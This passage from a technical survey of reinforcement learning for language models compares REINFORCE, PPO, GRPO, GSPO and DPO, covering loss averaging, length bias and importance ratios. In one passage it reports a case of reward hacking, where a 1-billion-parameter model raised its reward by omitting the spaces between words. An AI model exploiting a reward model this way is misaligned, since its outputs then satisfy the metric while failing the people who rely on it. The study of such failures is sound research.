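| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient, per token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

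The closest comparison of the two formulations is between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient. Vanilla policy gradient treats each token as an action, credits it with the rewards from that point on, and subtracts a learned estimate of the prefix's value. REINFORCE credits every token with the whole response's reward and subtracts a single running average of rewards.

REINFORCE was ahead by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points if the judgements are independent, not counting variation between training runs. The results are therefore consistent with no difference. The learned prefix values required an extra model but brought no visible benefit.

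The much larger gaps, of 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, are between vanilla policy gradient and PPO. Both methods treat tokens as actions, so the choice of formulation cannot explain those gaps. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE comes from a better baseline and several responses per prompt. The formulation cannot explain that lead either, because both methods use one advantage per response.

Ahmadian and colleagues also varied parts of PPO separately, using the Llama model on HH. They trained with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, where a lower λ makes PPO's advantages rely more on the critic. The lower λ was, the lower the reward. They concluded that accepting bias to reduce variance is not worthwhile in RLHF. But the harm from a low λ depends on the critic's errors, and Yuan and colleagues later got better results with λ below 1 after repairing the critic.

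Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference. Across all models and datasets, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average. Removing the importance ratio as well, with λ at 1, turned PPO into vanilla policy gradient, and performance stayed the same or improved slightly. Training took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little chance to move far enough for clipping to matter.

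They attribute these results to the strong starting policy, arguing that its concentrated probabilities keep the variance of the gradient low. After the first token of a response, the fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on its top choice and more than 90% on its top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The explanation is plausible for short texts, and the average response on HH with Llama had at most about 60 tokens for every method except RAFT and DPO. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, and the bound that Wei and colleagues derive increases with response length.

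### How well tuned was PPO?

The PPO model's responses on HH with Llama averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 chose the more helpful reply, and a 16-token reply has little room to be helpful. Such short responses suggest that the PPO run went wrong.

The hyperparameter search was also limited. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT and two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient. The extra rate probably made little difference, because they chose $10^{-6}$ for every method. But that was the lowest rate they tried, so we don't know whether PPO would have done better with a lower one.

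Results from other groups also suggest that PPO could have scored higher. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's earlier work on TL;DR and documented more than 20 details that affect training. Its best Pythia-6.9B model won nearly 80% of comparisons with the reference summaries. That figure is not directly comparable with 67.6%, because GPT-3.5 was the judge and training used a million sampled responses, while Ahmadian and colleagues used about 300,000 at most. Still, a win rate near 80% under any similar judge is hard to reconcile with the idea that PPO is unsuited to the task.

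In the same study, two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached a high penalized reward but won less than 20% of comparisons. In both, the model had learned to exploit the reward model by omitting the spaces between words. PPO's win rate evidently depends heavily on the details of a run. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports 57.3% on TL;DR and 45.5% on HH for PPO with Pythia-2.8B, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The HH figure is 16 points above the 29.2% that Ahmadian and colleagues got with a model more than twice as large.

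The experiments are good evidence that RLOO works well for short responses and is easier to run than PPO, but they don't show that modeling partial responses is useless. The only comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of modeling them showed no clear difference, and it tested a learned critic rather than accurate values.

### Later comparisons of PPO and GRPO

Later studies moved to math and code, where an exact checker provides the reward, and GRPO became the usual alternative to PPO. In these studies, ordinary PPO collapsed on long responses, but several versions with better value estimates matched or beat methods that use group baselines.

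Batch size explains part of the disagreement. In the math experiments of Wei and colleagues, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per batch, but this lead disappeared in large batches.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens of context. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. PPO with 128 responses matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO reached the same accuracy with 18–29% less compute than PPO. These terminal results come from one training run per setting.

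One of their experiments, on simulated control tasks, is closer to the question Ahmadian and colleagues asked. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a version that relied lightly on the critic's later predictions. On the hardest task, a running robot with 200 steps per episode, that version stayed ahead of GRPO even at the largest batch size, 65,536. Together, these results suggest that a separate baseline for each state can be worth having even when the critic has no other role. This is less clear for language models, whose critics are often worse at distinguishing one prefix from another.

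### Three ways to average the loss

A batch contains responses of different lengths, and the code has to combine all their token losses into one number. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss for token $t$ of response $i$, $n_i$ the length of that response, and $B$ the number of responses. Lambert describes three common methods:

- Per response: $\displaystyle \frac1B\sum_i\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}$, as in the original GRPO.
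- Per token: $\displaystyle \frac{\sum_i\sum_t\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}$, as in DAPO.
- By a fixed length: $\displaystyle \frac1B\sum_i\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}$, as in Dr. GRPO, where $L_{\max}$ is usually the maximum response length.

Suppose the correct response in the earlier example has 200 tokens, the wrong ones have 100, 200 and 500, and $L_{\max}$ is 2,500. The table shows the weight, in thousandths, on each token's log-probability gradient when advantages are mean-centered.

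| Response | Advantage | Per response | Per token | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 0.75 | 0.938 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.25 | −0.625 | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.25 | −0.313 | −0.25 | −0.025 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.025 |

The bandit gradient contains $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the sum of the token gradients. Averaging per response seems natural for a bandit because every response then counts equally, but it divides this sum by the response's length, which produces a different gradient. A fixed divisor only rescales the gradient of the objective that the bandit and the token-level MDP share.

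Per-token averaging is close to fixed-length normalization. Its weights in the table are ten times as large, but adjusting the learning rate can offset that. It also introduces a small bias, because the total number of tokens depends on the responses and changes from batch to batch. The bias is smaller in large batches, where the average length varies less.

### Why dividing by length favors long wrong answers

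When the code averages per response, each sample contributes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)=\frac{R-b}{n}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is the REINFORCE estimate for a response whose reward is $(R-b)/n$ instead of $R$. In the example, a wrong response has $R-b=-0.25$, so its effective reward is −0.0025 with 100 tokens and −0.0005 with 500. Training therefore favors the long wrong response over the short one, although both received zero reward. A correct response has $R-b=0.75$, so its effective reward is 0.0075 with 100 tokens and 0.0015 with 500, and training favors the short one.

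The baseline is no longer harmless either. Without the division, its contribution averages to zero. With it, and with $b$ fixed, the contribution is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{b}{n}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]=-\,b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\Big].$$

When $b$ is positive, this lowers the average of $1/n$, so responses get longer. Without a baseline, wrong answers with zero reward would contribute nothing to the gradient, whatever their length.

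Liu and colleagues identified this bias in GRPO and suggested that it accounts for some of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of improved reasoning. The derivation supports the claim that wrong answers get longer, but it does not by itself imply that the average response does. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, correct responses have weight $1-p$ and occur with probability $p$, while wrong ones have weight $-p$ and occur with probability $1-p$. The pressure to shorten correct responses and the pressure to lengthen wrong ones therefore have the same total strength, $p(1-p)$, and would cancel if length and correctness were unrelated. The average grows only if the model can lengthen the responses likely to fail without also lengthening those likely to succeed.

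The bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where texts fill a context of constant length and the division is harmless. In some comparisons of PPO with GRPO, both methods may therefore have this bias.

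### Evidence for Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five math benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter incorrect responses, with no loss of accuracy.

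This is what the derivation predicts, and the early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some of the added length was useful. Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed. The standard deviation affects how much weight each prompt gets, so it could also affect length if hard prompts lead to longer responses.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account of the bias and reports that a model trained on correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. This result fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because the two runs differ in training data as well as in exposure to the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and on incorrect responses, then repeated the experiments with the unbiased variant to test whether the bias had distorted the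 comparison. The trends in performance were the same. The bias seems to affect length more than accuracy, at least in these experiments.

*DAPO* (2025) makes a similar correction for a different reason. Averaging per response gives each token of a long response little weight, so the model learns too little from good long solutions and is penalized too weakly for gibberish or repetition in long responses. In the paper's experiments, this caused unhealthy increases in entropy and response length. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in all responses to a prompt, so every token in the group has the same weight apart from its advantage. Tokens still get less weight if their prompt produces long responses, unless the code divides by the total for the whole batch, as in Lambert's version.

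The paper added its changes to GRPO one at a time, training Qwen2.5-32B and testing it on the 2024 AIME:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring the loss on responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper limit for clipping | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + per-token averaging | 42 |
| + replacing prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong | 50 |

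Per-token averaging added one point, or about ten more correct answers out of 960 (32 sampled answers to each of the exam's 30 problems), which could easily be chance. According to the paper, the main benefits of the change are more stable training and healthier growth in response length. The largest gain came from replacing prompts whose responses all had the same reward. Responses to such prompts have zero advantage under any group baseline, so they contribute nothing to the gradient.

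Implementation details can undo any of these choices. Training code for large models often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before each update. Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long responses. For example, if the code computes a per-token average within each piece, a token in a piece full of short responses gets more weight than one in a piece full of long responses. With one response per piece, per-token averaging becomes per-response averaging, and the length bias returns.

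## Importance ratios and clipping, per token or per response

The bandit and token-level MDP formulations are equivalent only when the responses come from the model being trained, but in large-scale training they usually come from a slightly different model. PPO and GRPO correct for this with one importance ratio per token rather than one per response. This choice affects both what the model learns and how noisy the gradient estimate is.

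### Why a different model wrote the responses

Developers generate responses in large batches, because in a small batch many processors sit idle while the longest response finishes. They then split the batch into mini-batches and update the model after each one. With four mini-batches, the last update uses responses from a model that is three updates old. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, note that asynchronous systems, which generate responses and train at the same time, increase this lag. Successive versions of the model may even generate different parts of the same response.

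Some mismatch remains even if the model doesn't change between generation and training. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses, and a training engine, such as Megatron, computes the gradients. The two engines run the same network with different low-level code and sometimes different numerical precision, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

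Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the samples, as the inference engine computed it, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the same model as the training engine computes it. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues split each token's importance ratio into two factors:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

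The left factor measures the mismatch between the engines, and the right factor measures how far training has moved the policy since it generated the response.

### Three possible corrections

Importance sampling multiplies each sample by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. If the sample is a whole response, the weight is the product of the token ratios, $W=\prod_t w_t$, and the corrected gradient is

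$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,W\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is exact as long as $\mu$ could have produced every response that the current policy can.

The per-token correction gives each token only its own ratio:

$$\nabla \hat J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Han and Hu describe the surrogate $\hat J$, which keeps the old policy's prefixes and advantages, as a linear approximation to $J$ around $\mu$. A small step that improves $\hat J$ should therefore produce a better policy than $\mu$. But if numerical errors make $\mu$ worse than the model being trained, the updated model can be better than $\mu$ and still be worse than it was before the update.

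In the token-level MDP, the exact correction for an action is its own ratio times the ratio of the probabilities of reaching the state, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) derives. The formulation therefore does not itself imply the per-token ratio. In text generation, each state is a prefix that can arise in only one way, so the exact weight for token $t$ is the product $w_1w_2\cdots w_t$. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, call this the cumulative token ratio. They prove that it gives the right gradient with less variance than $W$, because $W$ also includes the ratios of later tokens, which average 1 and only add noise.

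Their proof requires each token's advantage under the current policy, but in practice they use the final reward of the sampled response, as GRPO does. The old policy generated the rest of that response, so dropping the importance ratios for later tokens leaves part of the mismatch between the two policies uncorrected.

In the earlier example with two-token responses, suppose training has raised the probability of an opening A from 0.5 to 0.6, and the probability of a second A after it from 0.8 to 0.9. The samples come from the old policy, and only AA earns a reward.

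| Logit | True gradient | Response-level ratio | Prefix ratio | Per-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Second token after A | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.045 |

For the second token, the per-token ratio does not account for the fact that an opening A has become more common, but the prefix ratio does. For the first token, neither ratio accounts for the fact that an opening A now leads to success more often. Only the response-level ratio corrects both errors.

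### How fast the response-level ratio becomes noisy

Zhang and colleagues also show how the variance of $W$ grows with length. If token ratios are independent and their average squared deviation from 1 is $\chi^2$ at every position, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = (1+\chi^2)^n - 1.$$

| Typical deviation of a token ratio | $\chi^2$ | Variance at 1,000 tokens | Variance at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
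| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.001 | 1.7 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 21,000 | about $10^{43}$ |

A common rule of thumb is to estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of weighted samples by $1+\mathrm{Var}(W)$. With a variance of 1.7, a batch of 1,000 responses has an effective sample size of about 370. With a variance of 22,000, one or two responses with huge weights would determine the update.

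RL researchers faced this problem long before language models. According to *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026), the standard approach in earlier work on learning from old data was to avoid the product of ratios. PPO also avoids it, and language-model training adopted PPO's per-token ratio as the default.

### The first-order argument for per-token ratios

Zheng and colleagues, of the Qwen team, gave the clearest defense of this default in December 2025. They start from the bandit objective and write each token ratio as $w_t = 1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is a small deviation (not the temporal-difference error that has the same symbol in PPO). Multiplying out and dropping all products of two or more deviations gives

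$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t.$$

The gradient of the right-hand side is the sum of the gradients of the token ratios, and $\nabla w_t = w_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$. Multiplying by the reward and averaging gives the per-token formula. In this account, an algorithm with per-token ratios approximately optimizes a response-level reward if the two policies are close.

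How close they must be depends on the length of the response. The next table uses 1,000 tokens with the same deviation at each.

| $\delta$ | Product | $1+\sum\delta_t$ | Weight of each token in the per-token gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 | 1.0001 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 2 | 1.001 |
| 0.01 | about 21,000 | 11 | 1.01 |

At a deviation of 0.01% ($\delta=0.0001$), the approximate objective is off by about 0.5%, but at 1% it is off by a factor of about 1,900. The last column shows that the gradient is less accurate than the objective. In the exact gradient every token has the weight $W$, which the approximation replaces with the token's own ratio. These weights are already off by about 10% at a deviation of 0.01%.

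These cases are pessimistic because real deviations have both signs, and they largely cancel since each ratio averages exactly 1 under the sampling policy. If each deviation is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, $W$ typically lies between 0.7 and 1.3 after 1,000 tokens, and the first-order sum gives the same range. With deviations of ±0.1, $W$ typically lies between 0.0003 and 0.16, but the sum ranges from about −2.2 to 4.2, even though $W$ is a ratio of probabilities and cannot be negative. So the argument holds for small random deviations and fails once the policy has moved substantially or the response is very long.

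### Clipping individual tokens

PPO and GRPO keep the policy close to the old one by clipping. For a token with advantage $A_t$, they maximize

$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip limits the ratio to the stated range and $w_t$ usually compares the current policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token with a positive advantage has become 1.3 times as probable. The expression is then constant at $1.2A_t$, so its gradient is zero and the token gets no further push. If the advantage is negative, the minimum is $1.3A_t$ and the gradient remains, because training should still reverse the increase. Clipping therefore stops an update only when the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

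Per-token clipping does not directly limit how much the probability of a whole response changes. A thousand tokens with ratios of 1.05 all stay within the clipping range, yet their product, the ratio for the whole response, is about $10^{21}$. Per-token ratios also don't account for how likely the current policy is to reach a prefix. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) constructs a response whose second token is certain after the first under both policies, so its ratio is exactly 1. If the current policy has almost stopped producing the first token, the algorithm still trains on the second at full weight, even though the policy would hardly ever reach that prefix.

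### GSPO's response-level ratio

In July 2025, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed an algorithm (GSPO) that computes one ratio per response and clips the response as a whole. To tame the product, GSPO takes its $n$-th root:

$$\bar w = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/n} = \exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big).$$

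The objective for each response is $\min(\bar wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(\bar w,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A)$, where $A$ is GRPO's group advantage. Without the root in $\bar w$, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

The paper's main argument is that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. It also objects that GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution, whereas importance sampling needs an average over many samples. That objection is weak, because a one-sample weighted estimate is still correct on average, and a batch averages over very many prefixes. A better reason to distrust per-token ratios is that they omit the corrections for the rest of the response. The first-order argument, which several of the same researchers published five months later, also implies that the units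 need not match when the policies are close.

GSPO's ratio also differs from the exact response-level correction, because taking the root changes its value. With the paper's clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, GSPO hardly reweights anything. For a response of 1,000 tokens, these limits allow the full ratio $W$ to lie between about 0.74 and 1.49, and for 10,000 tokens between about 0.05 and 55. The exact correction would weight a response at the upper limit by 1.49 or 55, but GSPO weights it by 1.0004. GSPO is therefore close to a policy gradient without importance weights that drops responses whose probability has already moved far enough.

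*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this reading with an experiment that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on math using GSPO, once with the response-level weights and once without them. Both runs used the same kind of clipping. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, so clipping rather than reweighting seems to account for GSPO's effect.

Differentiating the root also puts a factor of $1/n$ in front of the gradient. GSPO therefore has the same length bias as GRPO's per-response averaging.

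*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) criticizes GSPO for obscuring which tokens deserve credit, because all tokens in a response share one ratio. But an importance ratio measures how much the policy has changed at a token, not how much the token contributed to the reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so its per-token ratios don't show which tokens deserve credit either. The GSPO paper also describes a variant that combines the response-level ratio with a different advantage for each token. The criticism that tight clipping can slow learning is more plausible, because GSPO's clipping removes entire responses from the update.

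Diffusion language models refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so the usual next-token probabilities are undefined or take a lot of computation. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, therefore treat the response as one action, as in the bandit formulation, and estimate its probability with a lower bound. They found the plain response ratio "practically unusable" until they normalized it by length, as in GSPO. Their method raised the average Sudoku score of one 8-billion-parameter model from 15.7% to 86.0%, while the two earlier methods they tested reached at most 23.1%. In a separate comparison on Sudoku, splitting the same bound into per-token ratios led to unstable training and collapse.

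### Why mixture-of-experts models strain per-token ratios

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. This saves computation but makes token probabilities less stable, because a small change in the parameters can make the router pick different experts. The GSPO paper reports that a single update to the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. The numerator and denominator of $w_t$ then come from partly different networks. Small numerical differences between the two engines can have the same effect even when the parameters are identical.

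GSPO averages the log-ratios over the whole response, so large jumps at individual tokens have less effect. The Qwen team's earlier remedy was Routing Replay, which records the experts that the old policy used and activates the same ones when computing the new probabilities. Replay stabilizes the ratios but requires extra memory and communication, and it trains the model with forced routing that is not used when the model later generates text.

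Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. Only GRPO needed Routing Replay to train normally. At equal compute, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and scored better on math and programming benchmarks, although its clipping excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO's. They took this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, but discarding responses that have drifted too far might have helped by itself.

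The advantage is much smaller on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models with eight updates per batch and tested them on seven math benchmarks. The paper also tested GPG, which uses no importance ratios.

| Model | GRPO/DAPO | GSPO | GPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.9 | 31.3 | 31.9 |
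| Qwen3-14B | 41.5 | 42.3 | 42.2 |

The methods differ by at most 1.1 points, and removing the ratios worked about as well as GSPO. Lin and colleagues did not tune these baselines beyond their published or recommended settings, so the small gaps are weak evidence of which method is best, but they do suggest that GSPO's large advantage in the Qwen experiments comes mainly from the instability of MoE models.

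### The Qwen team's experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues tested what the first-order argument implies in practice. They used another model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, rewarded correct answers to 4,096 math problems, and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They generated responses with 8-bit numbers but trained with 16-bit numbers to make the engines disagree more.

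The basic algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and per-token ratios. It weights each token by $\pi_\theta/\mu$, which corrects for both sources of mismatch, but clips based only on $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. It does not divide by response length. Each update used 1,024 responses, so a batch of 2,048 was split into two updates.

With one update per batch, the policy did not change between sampling and the update, so the ratios corrected only the mismatch between the engines. MiniRL trained most stably and performed best. Without the correction, training soon collapsed and the entropy of the policy fell sharply. Dividing by response length kept training stable but lowered performance, as expected from the resulting length bias.

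More updates per batch made clipping and Routing Replay necessary. The paper compared two kinds of replay. R2 reuses the experts that the old model activates in the training engine, and R3 reuses those active in the inference engine.

| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The ratio correction was enough, and R3 brought no gain |
| 2 | Training collapsed early without clipping or without replay; R2 did better than R3 |
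| 4 | Training again collapsed early without either one; R3 did better than R2 |
| 8 | R3 did better than R2, which could not keep training stable |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that R3 preserves the approximation better but also changes the model being trained, even in the first update. This drawback would outweigh the benefit only when the policy drifts little. Once training was stable, the runs reached similar peak performance regardless of the number of updates per batch, so reusing a batch mainly saves time.

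The experiments used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours and are good evidence that both sources of mismatch matter for large MoE models. They don't show that per-token ratios are better than response-level ones, because the paper leaves clipping whole responses to future work. The collapse without ratios differs from the results of GPG and of GSPO without weights. This is probably because the Qwen team used low-precision generation, which makes the engine mismatch large, whereas the weights left out of the GSPO experiment mainly corrected for policy drift.

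The GSPO paper suggests that response-level ratios are less sensitive than token-level ratios to differences between the training and inference engines, so training could use the inference engine's probabilities directly instead of recomputing them. The paper offers this as an intuition and reports no test of it.

### Baselines when ratios are clipped

With exact importance ratios, a baseline still contributes nothing to the average gradient. This is no longer true when the ratios are limited, and adding a constant to every reward then changes the average gradient. Han and Hu (October 2026) studied how this affects group baselines when an algorithm caps the ratios, discards those outside a range, or clips them while keeping the token's gradient.

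Suppose responses have two tokens, and the old policy generates A as the first token with probability 0.5. Training has raised the probability that A is followed by another A from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise, so the gradient for the second token should be zero.

At the prefix A, the ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the log-probability derivatives are 0.2 and −0.8. The weighted derivatives average to

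$$0.5\times1.6\times0.2+0.5\times0.4\times(-0.8)=0.$$

If we clip the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the average becomes

$$0.5\times1.2\times0.2+0.5\times0.8\times(-0.8)=-0.2.$$

With a group-mean baseline of 0.5, every response that reaches this prefix has an advantage of +0.5. Half of all responses reach it, so the expected gradient is $0.5\times0.5\times(-0.2)=-0.05$. Training makes the second A less probable, although the choice has no effect on the reward.

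The group mean cannot remove this error because the clipping error differs between prefixes, and responses that pass through heavily clipped prefixes may earn more or less than average. Han and Hu prove that the bias equals the covariance between a response's reward and the sum of its clipping errors. Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average weighted gradient at each prefix from the gradient of the sampled token. (A score is the gradient of a log-probability.) The average is a sum over the vocabulary, so the algorithm can compute it. In the example, centering restores the correct gradient of zero.

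With response-level ratios, the average weighted gradient is constant for each prompt. Deviations from the group mean sum to zero, so they cancel that constant and centering changes nothing. Han and Hu therefore recommend using only the group mean for response-level ratios, and centering for per-token ratios that the algorithm limits.

Clipping can also do harm at the response level. In the example, clipping the whole-response ratios also gives −0.05. Han and Hu do not count this as bias because they define their response-level target as the covariance between the reward and the clipped, weighted gradient. Their results show which quantity each estimator recovers but don't measure the size of the errors in real training. Han and Hu also advise reducing the mismatch at its source, for example by using the same numerical precision in both engines.

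### Ratios for prefixes and blocks of tokens

Several methods from 2026 use a unit larger than a token but smaller than a response. Zhang and colleagues use the prefix ratio in CTPO. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over all tokens so far, so the logarithm's standard deviation grows with the square root of the token's position. A fixed clipping range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. CTPO therefore widens the range along the response, from about 0.98–1.05 at the first token to 0.78–1.65 at the hundredth.

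They trained two Qwen3 models to solve math problems with the help of a Python interpreter. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average over four competition benchmarks was 43.2% for GRPO, 47.7% for GSPO and 51.4% for CTPO. With 14 billion parameters, the averages were 54.6%, 55.5% and 58.8%. CTPO with a fixed clipping range scored 55.7% on the larger model, almost the same as GSPO, so most of CTPO's lead on that model comes from its clipping schedule. The schedule helped mainly on AIME 2025, where it added 9.5 points.

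Lei and colleagues tested larger delays by training an 8-billion-parameter model on responses that were two training steps old. Both GRPO and GSPO reached much lower rewards, with severe oscillations, so GSPO's response-level ratio does not solve the problem of old data. CISPO, which limits the weights but never drops a token's gradient, collapsed even without the delay. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies a token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it. This reduces the token's weight if any earlier choice has become unlikely, without multiplying thousands of ratios together. Lei and colleagues report more stable training and higher peak scores than the competing methods on models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. But the smallest ratio can fall but never rise as the prefix gets longer, so late tokens still tend to get less weight.

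Another approach groups neighboring tokens, on the grounds that an equation or a variable definition is one decision spread over several tokens. *HISPO* (2026) chooses the boundaries of such segments according to the model's entropy. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use blocks of a fixed length $K$, starting at each token. The plain product of the ratios in a block was too noisy and led to frequent clipping, so they use a weighted geometric mean:

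$$\exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\log w_{t+k-1}\Big),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k=1.$$

The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved on HumanEval. The last column is their method, MPO, which they built on PPO.

| Model | PPO | GRPO | DAPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.0 | 37.2 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59.8 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 84.1 |

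HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gains over PPO are two, seven and six problems. On MATH, blocks of two, three and five tokens gave 77.1%, 75.3% and 78.9%, so scores did not improve steadily with block length. In the best setting, about 82% of the weight is on the current token, so the ratio differs only slightly from PPO's. Other weights gave scores between 74.5% and 78.7%, which makes it hard to credit the gains to treating blocks as actions.

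## Token-level rewards from response-level preferences

These importance ratios all reweight a single score for the whole response. Another line of work gives each token its own reward. Labelers compare only complete responses, so their choices don't determine how to divide the score among tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) selects one division, although it was derived for the bandit formulation.

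### DPO as a bandit method

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor newly sampled responses. The original derivation, from 2023, treats each response as a single action. It takes the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, which also holds in the token-level MDP, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+V^*(x).$$

The derivation writes $V^*(x)$ as $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response. But the loss for training a reward model depends only on the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the unknown $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

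$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

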